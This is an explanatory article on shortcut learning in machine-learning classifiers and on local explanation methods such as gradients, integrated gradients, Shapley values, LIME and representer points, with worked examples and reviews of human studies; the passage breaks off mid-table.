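# Detecting spurious features and shortcut learning with local explanations, from text classifiers to image models

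## What a shortcut is, and how explaining one prediction could reveal it

Shortcut learning is a fault in which a machine-learning model gets the right answers from a cue unrelated to the task. The standard cases are classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples (the training data) to label new inputs, such as a film review as "positive" or "negative", or a photograph as "cow" or "sheep". If most of the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a classifier can do well by detecting grass, but it may then miss a cow on a beach. Since 2016, researchers have searched for such cues with local explanations, which describe what drove a model's output on one input, for example by giving a score to each word of a single review.

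Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gathered a scattered literature under one name. Earlier researchers had studied much the same trouble as dataset bias or as learning under covariate shift, and psychologists had met it in animals, where they call it unintended cue learning. One of the animal stories concerns rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by small differences in colour, which was odd, since a rat's eye barely registers colour. The rats were smelling the paint. (The story reached Geirhos and colleagues by personal communication, so it serves better as an illustration than as evidence.)

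When a model succeeds by using a cue that nobody meant it to use, researchers' most popular label for this is "Clever Hans behaviour". Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic before German audiences in the early 1900s. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was watching the questioner's posture and face to tell when to stop tapping his hoof.

The terms "shortcut", "spurious correlation" and "confounder" are often used interchangeably in the literature. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a taxonomy of the field, distinguishes them. It treats a task as a mapping from input features to a target, where some of the features are relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A correlation between the target and any other feature is spurious. A spurious feature is therefore a property of the input that correlates with the label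 in the training data but gives no legitimate reason for that label. A shortcut is a decision rule based on a spurious feature, which works on data like the training data but fails elsewhere. A model relies on a feature if changing the feature changes the model's output, and a dataset can contain many spurious features that a given model does not rely on.

The taxonomy's running example is a classifier that sorts photographs of birds into landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so a water background correlates with the label in the world as well as in the photographs. In the taxonomy, this is a world-induced correlation. Now suppose that one photographer took many of the waterbird pictures and signed them, while no landbird picture has a signature. The correlation between signatures and waterbirds comes only from how the pictures were collected, so it is sampling-induced.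 More careful collection could remove it, but even a perfectly representative sample of waterbirds would still show a lot of water.

### Three questions about one word

Anyone who finds a suspicious word in a classifier faces three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the word correlates with the label, which can be settled by counting labels in the dataset. The second is whether the model relies on the word, which takes an experiment on the model to find out. The third is whether that reliance is unjustified, and to answer it someone has to decide what the task is supposed to be.

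*Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) uses the word "Spielberg" as an example. Steven Spielberg's films tend to get good reviews, so his name correlates with positive reviews, though the name itself expresses no praise. In an invented dataset of 1,000 reviews, half of them positive, 100 might mention Spielberg, and 80 of those 100 might be positive.

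| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions Spielberg | 80 | 20 |
| Does not mention him | 420 | 480 |

The odds of a positive label are 80 to 20, or 4, when the name appears, and 420 to 480, or 0.875, when it does not. The odds ratio is 4 / 0.875, about 4.6. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association, so the correlation is clearly strong.

Suppose we train two classifiers on these reviews. The first is a logistic regression, a model that adds up a weight for each feature and turns the sum into a probability. Its only feature is whether the name appears. It will learn a weight of ln 4.57, about 1.52, and will give every Spielberg review an 80% chance of being positive and every other review a 47% chance. The second classifier gives the name a weight of zero and relies on words like "masterpiece" and "boring". The odds ratio is 4.6 in both cases because it depends only on the reviews.

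Tabulating the models' predictions doesn't help either. If the classifier that ignores the name were always right, it would call 80 of the 100 Spielberg reviews positive, and its predictions would show the same odds ratio of 4.6. The difference between the models appears when the experimenter replaces "Spielberg" with another director's name, leaves the rest of the review alone and runs each model again. The logistic regression's predicted probability of "positive" drops from 80% to 47%, while the other model's output doesn't change. This is a counterfactual test, in which the experimenter changes only the suspected feature and measures how the output responds.

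A quicker check looks at the 20 negative reviews that mention Spielberg, where the name is associated with a positive label but the correct label is negative. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, uses this check as a screen. It measures how often the model still predicts the associated label on such examples and compares that rate with the rate on examples without the cue. If the rate is significantly higher, the feature moves on to a counterfactual test. The screen alone would not be enough, because negative reviews of Spielberg's films might be milder in tone than other negative reviews, and a model that relies on tone would then misclassify them more often without using the name.

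Hardly anyone would defend a sentiment classifier that relies on the director's name, and when Wang and Culotta had two people mark words as spurious or genuine, the two agreed on 96% of them. Other words are harder to classify. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, compare "Titanic" with "not". Both can correlate with sentiment in a set of reviews. "Titanic" does so because of how the reviews were collected. For instance, search engines may return positive reviews for famous films. "Not" also correlates with sentiment because it changes what the sentence means, and a human reader needs it too.

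Joshi and colleagues define the difference precisely with two probabilities from the theory of causation. The probability of necessity is the chance that, in an example with both the feature and the label, the correct label would change if the feature were replaced by something else that fits the context. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that, in an example with neither, adding the feature would produce the label. For "Titanic" and a positive review, both are about zero. For "not" and a negative review, necessity is high because deleting the word often reverses the verdict, but sufficiency is low because many sentences with "not" are favourable. These values change with context. In "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", the judgement depends entirely on the film's title.

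Replacing "Titanic" is a fair test because a good model's output should stay the same. A good model's output should change when "not" is replaced, so a change there isn't evidence of a fault. The model may still be at fault if it calls a review negative whenever "not" occurs and ignores the words around it. To detect that, an experimenter has to keep "not" and vary the rest of the sentence, which creates new difficulties.

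Joshi and colleagues ran into this in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The suspected cue there is the number of words the two sentences share. They tested the language model RoBERTa-large on pairs that share most or all of their words but where one sentence does not follow from the other. It got 56.2% of such pairs right in a challenge set called HANS and 93.6% in the development data of MNLI, the dataset they had trained it on. The HANS pairs also require some grammar that is rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice. The low score therefore reflects both the shortcut and the model's inexperience with that grammar, and it is hard to say how much each contributes.

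The taxonomy's birds make the same point about judgement from another side. If the task were to name the habitat in the photograph, the water would be the relevant feature and the bird's plumage the spurious one, with not a pixel changed. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* gives some idea of how differently researchers draw the line. This review of 287 papers (2024) found that 44% of them treated a correlation as spurious because it would not generalise to new data, 36% because it was irrelevant to the task, 28% because it was harmful and 18% because a human would not use it. (Some papers gave more than one reason.)

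Formal definitions have not ended the disagreement. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines a spurious attribute as one that is non-predictive of the label. The 2024 taxonomy objects that a feature can be spurious even if it accompanies the label in every example. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) instead compares the training and deployment distributions. In training, the spurious feature carries information about the target that the core feature lacks, but in deployment it carries none. This definition is mathematically clean, but someone must still specify what deployment will look like. If Spielberg keeps making well-liked films, his name will stay informative and so won't qualify as spurious, no matter how little it has to do with what a reviewer wrote.

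### Why test accuracy misses a shortcut

A shortcut usually does not produce a bad test score, because developers shuffle their labelled data, train on one part and hold back the rest as a test set. Both parts therefore come from the same distribution, and statisticians call such a test set i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed). If Spielberg's name happens to go with praise in the training part, it will also go with praise in the test part.

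The invented reviews show how overall accuracy can completely hide a shortcut. Suppose one classifier uses the content of every review and is right on 80% of the Spielberg reviews and 80% of the others. A second classifier does equally well on the 900 reviews without the name but calls every Spielberg review positive. On a test set with the same make-up as the table, both get 800 of 1,000 reviews right, the second by getting 720 of the other reviews and 80 of the Spielberg reviews. If Spielberg then makes a run of poor films and only 20 of the 100 reviews are positive, the first classifier still gets 800 right, while the second gets 740. The second classifier's overall accuracy falls by only six points, although its accuracy on the Spielberg reviews falls from 80% to 20%.

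Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training a small neural network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures with that layout easily, but it dropped to random guessing when the shapes were no longer confined to those corners, because it had learned position. At least three rules fit the original pictures, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and i.i.d. testing cannot distinguish them. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that solves the training data and the i.i.d. test but fails on data from a different distribution, where the intended solution still works.

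A network seems to settle on position when shape would do largely because it learns the easier rule first. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks on handwritten digits whose colour correlated with their class. The networks learned the colour quickly, and the digit became dominant only later. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) contains a proof for a simple case in which the true rule is exclusive-or (true when exactly one of two inputs is true) and the data also contain a simpler linear cue. A two-layer network ends up dominated by the cue when the spurious correlation is as strong as possible. Li and colleagues note that large language models also exploit shortcuts in their datasets.

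The obvious remedy is to test on data in which the cue no longer predicts the label. Wang and Culotta do this by scoring a classifier separately on what they call the minority group, the sentences where a spurious word suggests the wrong label, such as negative sentences that mention Spielberg. But each such test requires someone to suspect a particular cue first. Randomising the size of the stars and moons, for example, would expose a network that counts white pixels but miss one that relies on position.

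### Scoring the parts of one input

Local explanations are attractive because they can reveal a possible shortcut that the developer had not thought of beforehand. For example, she might look at one confident prediction and find most of the credit on the word "Spielberg", which she could not have learned from an accuracy figure. The most common kind is a feature attribution, which gives each word, pixel or region a score for its contribution to the output. For an image, researchers usually draw the scores as colours over the picture and call the result a heatmap. Three ways of computing the scores recur throughout the literature.

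The gradient is the simplest. Write $f(x)$ for the model's score for one label on the input $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_d)$. The score of feature $i$ is then

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justified its use on images by analogy with a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight measures the pixel's importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives. Pixels with large derivatives are those that need the least change to affect the score the most. One backward pass through the network yields all of them.

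Gradients fail where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the output would not be 1 without $x$. A model that is already certain because of a spurious word can behave in the same way, and the word then gets no score. Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of any information, such as a black image, and adds up the gradients on the straight line between the two:

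$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

The scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the two outputs. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, $x$ receives a score of 1. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Here the players are features. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in a set $S$ are present. Then

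$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to the features in $S$, and the fraction in front makes the sum an average over every order in which the features could be added. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of one term per feature, this is the only one with three properties they consider desirable. One of these, consistency, requires that a feature's score never fall when the model changes to depend on it more. Exact computation involves all $2^d$ sets of features, so beyond about twenty features one has to sample.

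Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through the example $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. Suppose $x_1$ is 1 if a review contains "Spielberg" and $x_2$ is 1 if it contains "masterpiece", so the model gives a score of 1 only when both words occur. The derivative with respect to each feature is the value of the other, so the gradient gives each word a score of 1, and these scores sum to 2, twice the model's output. For integrated gradients with baseline $(0, 0)$, both features equal $\alpha$ at each point on the line from the baseline to the input, so each word gets $\int_0^1 \alpha\, d\alpha = 1/2$. The Shapley value is also 1/2 for each word, the average of the 0 it contributes when added first and the 1 it contributes when added second.

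If the baseline is instead $(1, 0)$, a review that already contains "Spielberg", integrated gradients gives "Spielberg" 0 and "masterpiece" 1. As Sarpong and Commey say, neither answer is an error, since each compares the input with a different baseline. But the difference matters a lot when looking for shortcuts, because the model relies on "Spielberg" as much as before (removing the word drops the score from 1 to 0), yet the explanation attributes nothing to it. Similarly, a black caption in an image gets zero attribution against a black baseline, however the model uses it, because the formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, which is zero.

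Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can also disagree when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input, while the Shapley value splits the output evenly between $x_1$ and $x_2$. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two results somewhat subjective.

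Attribution scores are evidence of which features a model relies on, but only under the conventions of the method that produced them. Sarpong and Commey stress that most such scores measure association relative to a reference, and that reading them as the effect of changing a feature takes further assumptions, which authors seldom state. It is therefore safer to treat a high score on "Spielberg" as a lead and test it by swapping the name. The scores also don't show whether the model is justified in relying on a feature. "Not" and "Titanic" may top a list with equal scores, and the reader has to know already that only "not" is a good reason for the prediction.

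Some local explanations don't use these formulas. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour near one input and uses its weights as the scores. A training-example explanation identifies the training examples that most raised or lowered an output. For instance, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) traces a network's misclassification of a sheep as a cow to a training photograph of a sheep with a red patch added. Other methods edit the input, replacing a word or painting over a region, to see whether the prediction changes.

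## Wolves in snow and newsgroup headers: the LIME experiments of 2016

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the explanation method LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) and tested whether people could use it to recognise a bad classifier. LIME is model-agnostic because it needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs, whereas computing a gradient requires access to the inside of a network. It therefore works in the same way on a neural network, a random forest or a program on someone else's server. LIME alters the input many times, records how the output changes and condenses the results into a short list of scores.

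### How LIME scores the words of a sentence

LIME first breaks the input into parts that a person can recognise. In a text these are words, even if the classifier itself represents them as lists of numbers. In a photograph they are superpixels, patches of adjoining pixels that look alike. LIME then makes altered versions of the input by deleting random sets of words or greying out random sets of patches, and runs the classifier on every version. Finally, it fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs, giving more weight to errors on versions closer to the original. The linear model adds up a score for each word or patch that is present, and these scores are the explanation.

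In symbols, let $x$ be the original input, $z$ an altered version, and $z'$ the list of ones and zeros that records which parts $z$ keeps. Let $f(z)$ be the classifier's probability for the label in question. The explanation is the model $g$, from a family $G$ of simple models, that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 .$$

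The weight is $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as distance grows. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complicated explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero if $g$ uses at most $K$ words and to infinity if it uses more, which keeps the explanation short enough to read. Finding the best $K$ words exactly is intractable, so they choose $K$ words with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes most scores to zero, and then fit the scores of those words by least squares.

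An invented classifier gives the review "Spielberg disappoints again" a 70% chance of being positive. Keeping or deleting each of the three words produces only eight versions, so the fit can include each one once. On real texts, LIME draws thousands of random samples. To keep the arithmetic short, each deleted word halves a version's weight, and $g$ includes a constant.

| Words kept | Classifier's output $f$ | Weight | Linear model $g$ |
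|---|---|---|---|
| Spielberg disappoints again | 0.70 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Spielberg disappoints | 0.70 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| Spielberg again | 0.80 | 1/2 | 0.87 |
| disappoints again | 0.10 | 1/2 | 0.17 |
| Spielberg | 0.80 | 1/4 | 0.87 |
| disappoints | 0.10 | 1/4 | 0.17 |
| again | 0.50 | 1/4 | 0.37 |
| (none) | 0.50 | 1/8 | 0.37 |

The best fit has a constant of 0.37 and scores of +0.50 for "Spielberg", −0.20 for "disappoints" and 0 for "again". With $K = 2$, the explanation omits "again". The other two scores suggest fairly clearly that the classifier labeled a negative review positive because of the director's name.

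LIME's score of 0.50 is a weighted average of two effects. Deleting "Spielberg" from the full sentence lowers the output by 0.60, while deleting it after "disappoints" has been removed lowers it by 0.30. The 0.60 counts double because it comes from versions closer to the original. If all eight versions had equal weight, the score would be 0.45. The size of a LIME score therefore depends partly on $\sigma$, which the user has to choose.

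The linear model is also slightly wrong everywhere in the table, because the effect of the name depends on whether "disappoints" is present, and a sum of separate scores cannot express that dependence. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the input, and they suggest measuring the error of the fit and showing it to the user. They also point out that some cues do not belong to any separate part of the input. A classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro" relies on a tint that covers the whole picture, so greying out patches cannot explain its predictions.

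The experiments tested whether LIME finds the words a classifier uses, with logistic regressions and decision trees trained to use at most ten words in any one review of a book or DVD. LIME's ten-word explanations recovered more than 90% of those words on average. The test is mild because these classifiers are simple, but a rival method based on gradients did much worse. LIME took under three seconds to explain one prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees and about ten minutes for one from Inception, Google's image network.

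### The word "Posting"

Researchers have long tested text classifiers on the 20 Newsgroups dataset, a collection of messages from online discussion groups. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. It classified 94% of the held-out messages correctly. However, LIME's explanations gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Deleting the headers did not fix the problem, because the classifier then used the names of people who posted often.

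This flaw was accidental and had gone unnoticed for years. In an earlier study that Ribeiro and colleagues cite, people examined many of a classifier's mistakes on the same dataset without noticing a problem with the data. Many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers for this task that would not have worked on other data.

The classifier that scored 94% on the newsgroup test set did much worse on other text. Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on atheism and 819 on Christianity, and its accuracy on these was 57.3%, where guessing would score about 50%. They also trained a second classifier on messages from which they had removed many of the suspicious words by hand. It scored 69.0% on the web pages but only 88.6% on the newsgroup test set, so choosing between the two by test accuracy would have meant picking the one that did worse on the web pages.

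They then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, which of the two classifiers would do better in the real world. The workers knew the basics of religion but were not machine-learning experts. Each saw explanations from both classifiers for six messages, with at most six words highlighted in each. The workers were good at choosing with LIME and fairly good with a cruder method that deletes the most influential words until the prediction changes, so much of the benefit probably came from seeing influential words at all.

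In a further experiment, workers repaired the worse classifier. Ten workers each looked at explanations of ten messages, with ten words highlighted in each, and marked the words they thought the classifier should ignore. Ribeiro and colleagues deleted each worker's marked words from the training data and trained ten new classifiers. Five new workers then repeated the process on each of these, which produced 50 classifiers, and a final round produced 250. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average. By the end, the classifiers did much better on the religion web pages, although the workers did not know about those pages.

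Workers also removed more words, and improved the classifiers more, when a selection routine picked messages whose explanations covered many different important words. They removed about 200 words along each chain of three rounds with these messages, against 157 with random ones. The workers largely agreed with one another. At least half of them marked 174 of the 200 words, and all of them marked 68. Such agreement is easy to understand for a word like "Host", which has no plausible bearing on whether a message is about Christianity.

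### Ten photographs of wolves and huskies

Ribeiro and colleagues built a bad image classifier on purpose. They hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then trained a logistic regression on features from an early layer of Inception. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

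The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten of the classifier's predictions, eight of them correct, without any explanation. The two mistakes were a husky in snow, which the classifier had called a wolf, and a wolf without snow, which it had called a husky. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the two animals apart. They then saw the same ten pictures with LIME's explanations, which showed only the patches that had counted towards the prediction, and answered the same questions again. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow, the background or something equivalent.

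Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and 12 named snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 named snow. The 12 who named snow at first had also speculated about other patterns. After the explanations, the students were much more certain that snow was the deciding factor.

The classifier's reliance on snow was easy to spot, though. Its answer matched the background in all ten pictures, and its only two mistakes were the pictures where the background didn't fit the animal. Nearly half of the students noticed the pattern from the photographs alone. Snow also has an everyday name and fills a large, connected part of the picture, and a student of machine learning knows at once that it should not determine an animal's species. The experiment shows that explanations help people recognise a flaw of this kind, but not that they would help with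 a faint or unfamiliar one. Later researchers tested this with shortcuts that users did not know about.

The experiment also lacked some controls. The same students answered twice, and no group looked at the pictures again without explanations, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about the question for longer. No one saw explanations of a sound classifier either, so it is unclear whether the students became more discerning or just more suspicious. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) gives some reason to worry about missing controls. It reanalyses an experiment in which people judged, with an AI's help, whether texts were deceptive. Explanations reliably improved their decisions whether they showed similar examples, words highlighted by LIME, or words highlighted at random. Random patches are unlikely to have led thirteen more students to name snow, but the fall in trust,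 from ten students to three, is weaker evidence without a comparison group.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested less obvious planted cues, using a computer program to simulate the human user. They added ten artificial features to sets of reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of one class and 20% of the other. In the test data it appeared in 10% of both, which made it useless for prediction. They trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracy was almost identical but whose test accuracy differed by at least five percentage points. The program flagged every artificial feature that appeared in an explanation and chose the forest with fewer suspect predictions. It chose correctly more often with LIME than with the cruder deletion method, which is good evidence that the cues appear in LIME's explanations. However, the program could identify every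 artificial feature it encountered, while a real person has to work out which features are suspect.

### When the odd-looking word is good evidence

*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) surveys 15 studies of what it calls explanation-based human debugging, in which people read explanations of a language-processing model and give feedback that developers then use to fix the model. The newsgroup repair is its worked example. The evidence is narrower than one might expect from 15 studies. Five used the 20 Newsgroups data, which has many obvious artefacts. Only two used pre-trained language models such as BERT, although these already dominated the field, and four replaced the human with a simulation.

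The survey supports the suspicion that people mostly catch obvious faults. One of the 15 studies tested a system that describes a model's overall behaviour instead of single predictions. The system worked better on gender bias in an abusive-language detector than on a subtler fault in a sentiment classifier, caused by training on one type of product and testing on another. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni prefer local explanations for this kind of detail, but note that someone then has to read many of them. They also warn that human feedback is imperfect, and they consider the method unsuitable for some tasks, such as detecting fake reviews, because lay people are generally bad at it.

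People who cannot do a task well may also misjudge which words are relevant to it. In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) studied words that predict a label well but look wrong to a human reader, using classifiers trained on Amazon reviews from five product categories. The word "problems" predicted a positive review, because satisfied buyers write "no more problems" or "without any problems". For car products, "fit" predicted a negative review, because buyers expect a part to fit and mention it mainly when it doesn't.

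In a crowdsourced experiment, 300 people each judged four such words. They said which sentiment the word suggested, listed situations in which a reviewer might use it that way, and said whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. "Yes" always counted as the correct answer to the last question, because Qu, Arguello and Wang had kept only words whose removal significantly reduced a classifier's performance. Participants without help got the sentiment right half the time, no better than guessing. In only half of those cases, they also said the AI should use the word. If these people had been marking words for deletion, as the newsgroup workers did, they would have discarded a lot of useful evidence.

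The other participants had one or two of three aids: a pie chart of how often the word occurred in positive and negative training reviews, a sample of those reviews, and a list of common phrases containing the word. The pie chart alone made people more accurate, but they did not find it more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than having no aid. Reviews or phrases helped them think of valid situations. The best results came from combining the pie chart with one of the other two, though no combination made people more confident in their answers.

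People act on their sense of what a feature should mean. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) had people think aloud as they worked with an AI's predictions, and identified three kinds of intuition that led them to overrule the AI. One was intuition about features, which they used to find evidence in the explanation that discredited the prediction. The students used this kind of intuition to notice that the classifier relied on snow, but it might also lead someone to wrongly dismiss "fit".

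*Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (Qu, Guo and Wang, 2025) examines a task that people find much harder, telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. An earlier study of Chicago hotels had found that the word "Chicago" was a strong sign of a fake. In the new experiment, 220 crowd workers saw either predictive words alone or descriptions of the language patterns that might lie behind such words, for example that fake reviews often use prominent place or brand names. They then had to spot fakes without an algorithm's help, and those who had seen the patterns did significantly better. This comparison is more demanding than the before-and-after design of the husky experiment because both groups received information derived from real predictive words.

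Large language models had generated the patterns by proposing reasons why each word might be predictive. Such reasons can sound right and be false, so Qu, Guo and Wang tested them on 800 genuine and 800 fake reviews. Adding the patterns to the instructions raised the accuracy of four language models by two to five percentage points. One of the four, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, improved from 66.9% to 69.6%. When it had to propose patterns from its general knowledge about deception, without seeing the predictive words, its accuracy was 59.9%, lower than with no patterns at all.

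In a small follow-up study, eight participants saw a classifier's predictions with the influential words highlighted. The words alone confused all eight, and several made up their own reasons for the highlighting, which varied from person to person. When they saw the patterns beside the words, most participants accepted some patterns and rejected others based on what they already believed. That is a sensible way to read an explanation, but it means they still relied on the intuitions that had failed them when they saw only the words.

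### Who decides that a word should not count

Qu, Arguello and Wang write that a predictive word may look strange either because it is an accident of the training data or because it reflects a real pattern that is hard to see from the word alone. They wanted only words of the second kind, so they selected those that still helped on held-out reviews. That test would also justify using newsgroup header words such as "Posting", because accuracy on the newsgroup test set fell from 94.0% to 88.6% when Ribeiro and colleagues removed many of the suspicious words from the messages.

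It is also debatable whether participants were wrong to reject "problems". The Amazon classifiers took single words as input, and Qu, Arguello and Wang had removed stop words, the common words that usually include "no". The classifier therefore could not use the phrase "no problems" and used "problems" as a proxy for it. The full phrase is a good reason to call a review positive, but the word alone is not, and a classifier that relies on it may misclassify "problems since I bought it". A participant who said that the AI should not treat "problems" as strong evidence was marked wrong for an answer that many engineers would defend.

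How useful the word "Chicago" is to a classifier depends on where the classifier will be used. Qu, Guo and Wang trained classifiers on the Chicago reviews and tested them on 480 reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles. A classifier that used single words got 74.0% right, one that used only scores for the language patterns got 71.7%, and one that used both got 77.9%. The second caught far more of the fakes than the first (86% against 60%). In the other three cities, the names of those cities were among the strongest signs of a fake. So the word "Chicago" is useless in Houston, but the habit of naming the city is still a sign of a fake there. Even that habit may be specific to the dataset, since crowd workers wrote the fake reviews in all four cities for researchers, and people who fake reviews for a living may write differently.

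## Yeh and colleagues: tracing a prediction to training examples

LIME scores the words or patches of an input. Chih-Kuan Yeh and his co-authors also worked on such scores, and they developed ways to trace a prediction back to the training examples behind it. Three of their papers are relevant to finding shortcuts, and the experiment closest to shortcut detection uses heatmaps.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, made composite pictures with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained two networks on them. In the first network's training data, the animal always matched the caption, and the network learned to rely on the animal. For the second network, they replaced the animal at random in 60% of the pictures, and this network learned to rely on the caption, which is a shortcut if the task is to recognise animals.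 Both networks scored above 95% in testing. The second was right 98% of the time with only the caption and 50% of the time with only the animal.

Sixteen people then looked at pictures, predictions and heatmaps, and judged which half the network used. Each person judged both networks with four kinds of heatmap, giving 32 judgements per kind. They were right 47% of the time with gradients, 50% with smoothed gradients and 53% with integrated gradients, so with these three standard methods they did about as well as guessing. With the fourth kind, which Yeh and colleagues designed, they were right 88% of the time.

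The fourth heatmap minimises a measure called infidelity. Let $s(x)$ be the list of scores for input $x$, $f$ the model's output, and $I$ a random change that the experimenter subtracts from the input. The infidelity is

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top s(x) - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big],$$

the average squared gap between the change in output that the scores predict and the change that occurs. Suppose that removing the caption lowers the output by 0.9 and removing the animal changes nothing. A heatmap that gives the caption 0.9 and the animal 0 has an infidelity of zero. One that gives them 0.5 and 0.4 is wrong by 0.4 each time, so its infidelity is 0.16.

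The 88% result is less impressive than it looks, because the experiment changed the picture only by removing its left or right half. The designers knew where the caption was and built the heatmap around that division. Someone who had not thought of captions would not have known which regions to remove.

A second measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the scores when the input moves by at most a small distance $r$:

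$$\max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|s(y) - s(x)\|.$$

A heatmap that is the same for every input has zero sensitivity but is useless, so low sensitivity is only useful when infidelity is also low. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of an image lowered both. On handwritten digits, sensitivity fell from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84.

### An output as a sum over training examples

A year earlier, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, had shown how to write a network's output as a sum with one term for each training example. The method looks only at the last layer. Everything before that layer turns an input $x_i$ into a list of numbers $h_i$, its features, and the last layer multiplies them by a matrix of weights $W$ to get one score per class, $z_i = W h_i$. Suppose that training minimises the average loss $L$ over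 $n$ examples plus an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n L(z_i, y_i) + \lambda \|W\|^2 .$$

When training has converged, the gradient with respect to $W$ is zero. By the chain rule, this means

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\, h_i^\top + 2\lambda W = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad W = \sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i h_i^\top \quad\text{with}\quad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}.$$

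The last-layer weights are therefore a weighted sum of the training examples' features. Multiplying by the features $h_t$ of a test input gives

$$z_t = \sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i\, (h_i^\top h_t).$$

Each term, the representer value of one training example, is the product of the example's weight $\alpha_i$ and its similarity to the test input, as measured by the network's features. The weight has one entry per class. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the entry for a class is positive if the example has that label and negative otherwise, and it is larger in magnitude the worse the network fits the example. Yeh and colleagues call training examples with positive values excitatory, because they raise the score for the class, and those with negative values inhibitory.

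In an invented example, a network is trained on three short reviews. Its single output is positive for a good review and negative for a bad one, and its three features respond to Spielberg's name, praise and complaint. To keep the numbers simple, the loss is half the squared difference between the output and the label, and $\lambda$ is 1/6, so $2\lambda n = 1$ and each training review's weight is its label minus the network's output. The test review is "Spielberg disappoints", with features (2, 0, 1).

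| Training review | Label | Features | Output | Weight | Similarity to test review | Representer value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
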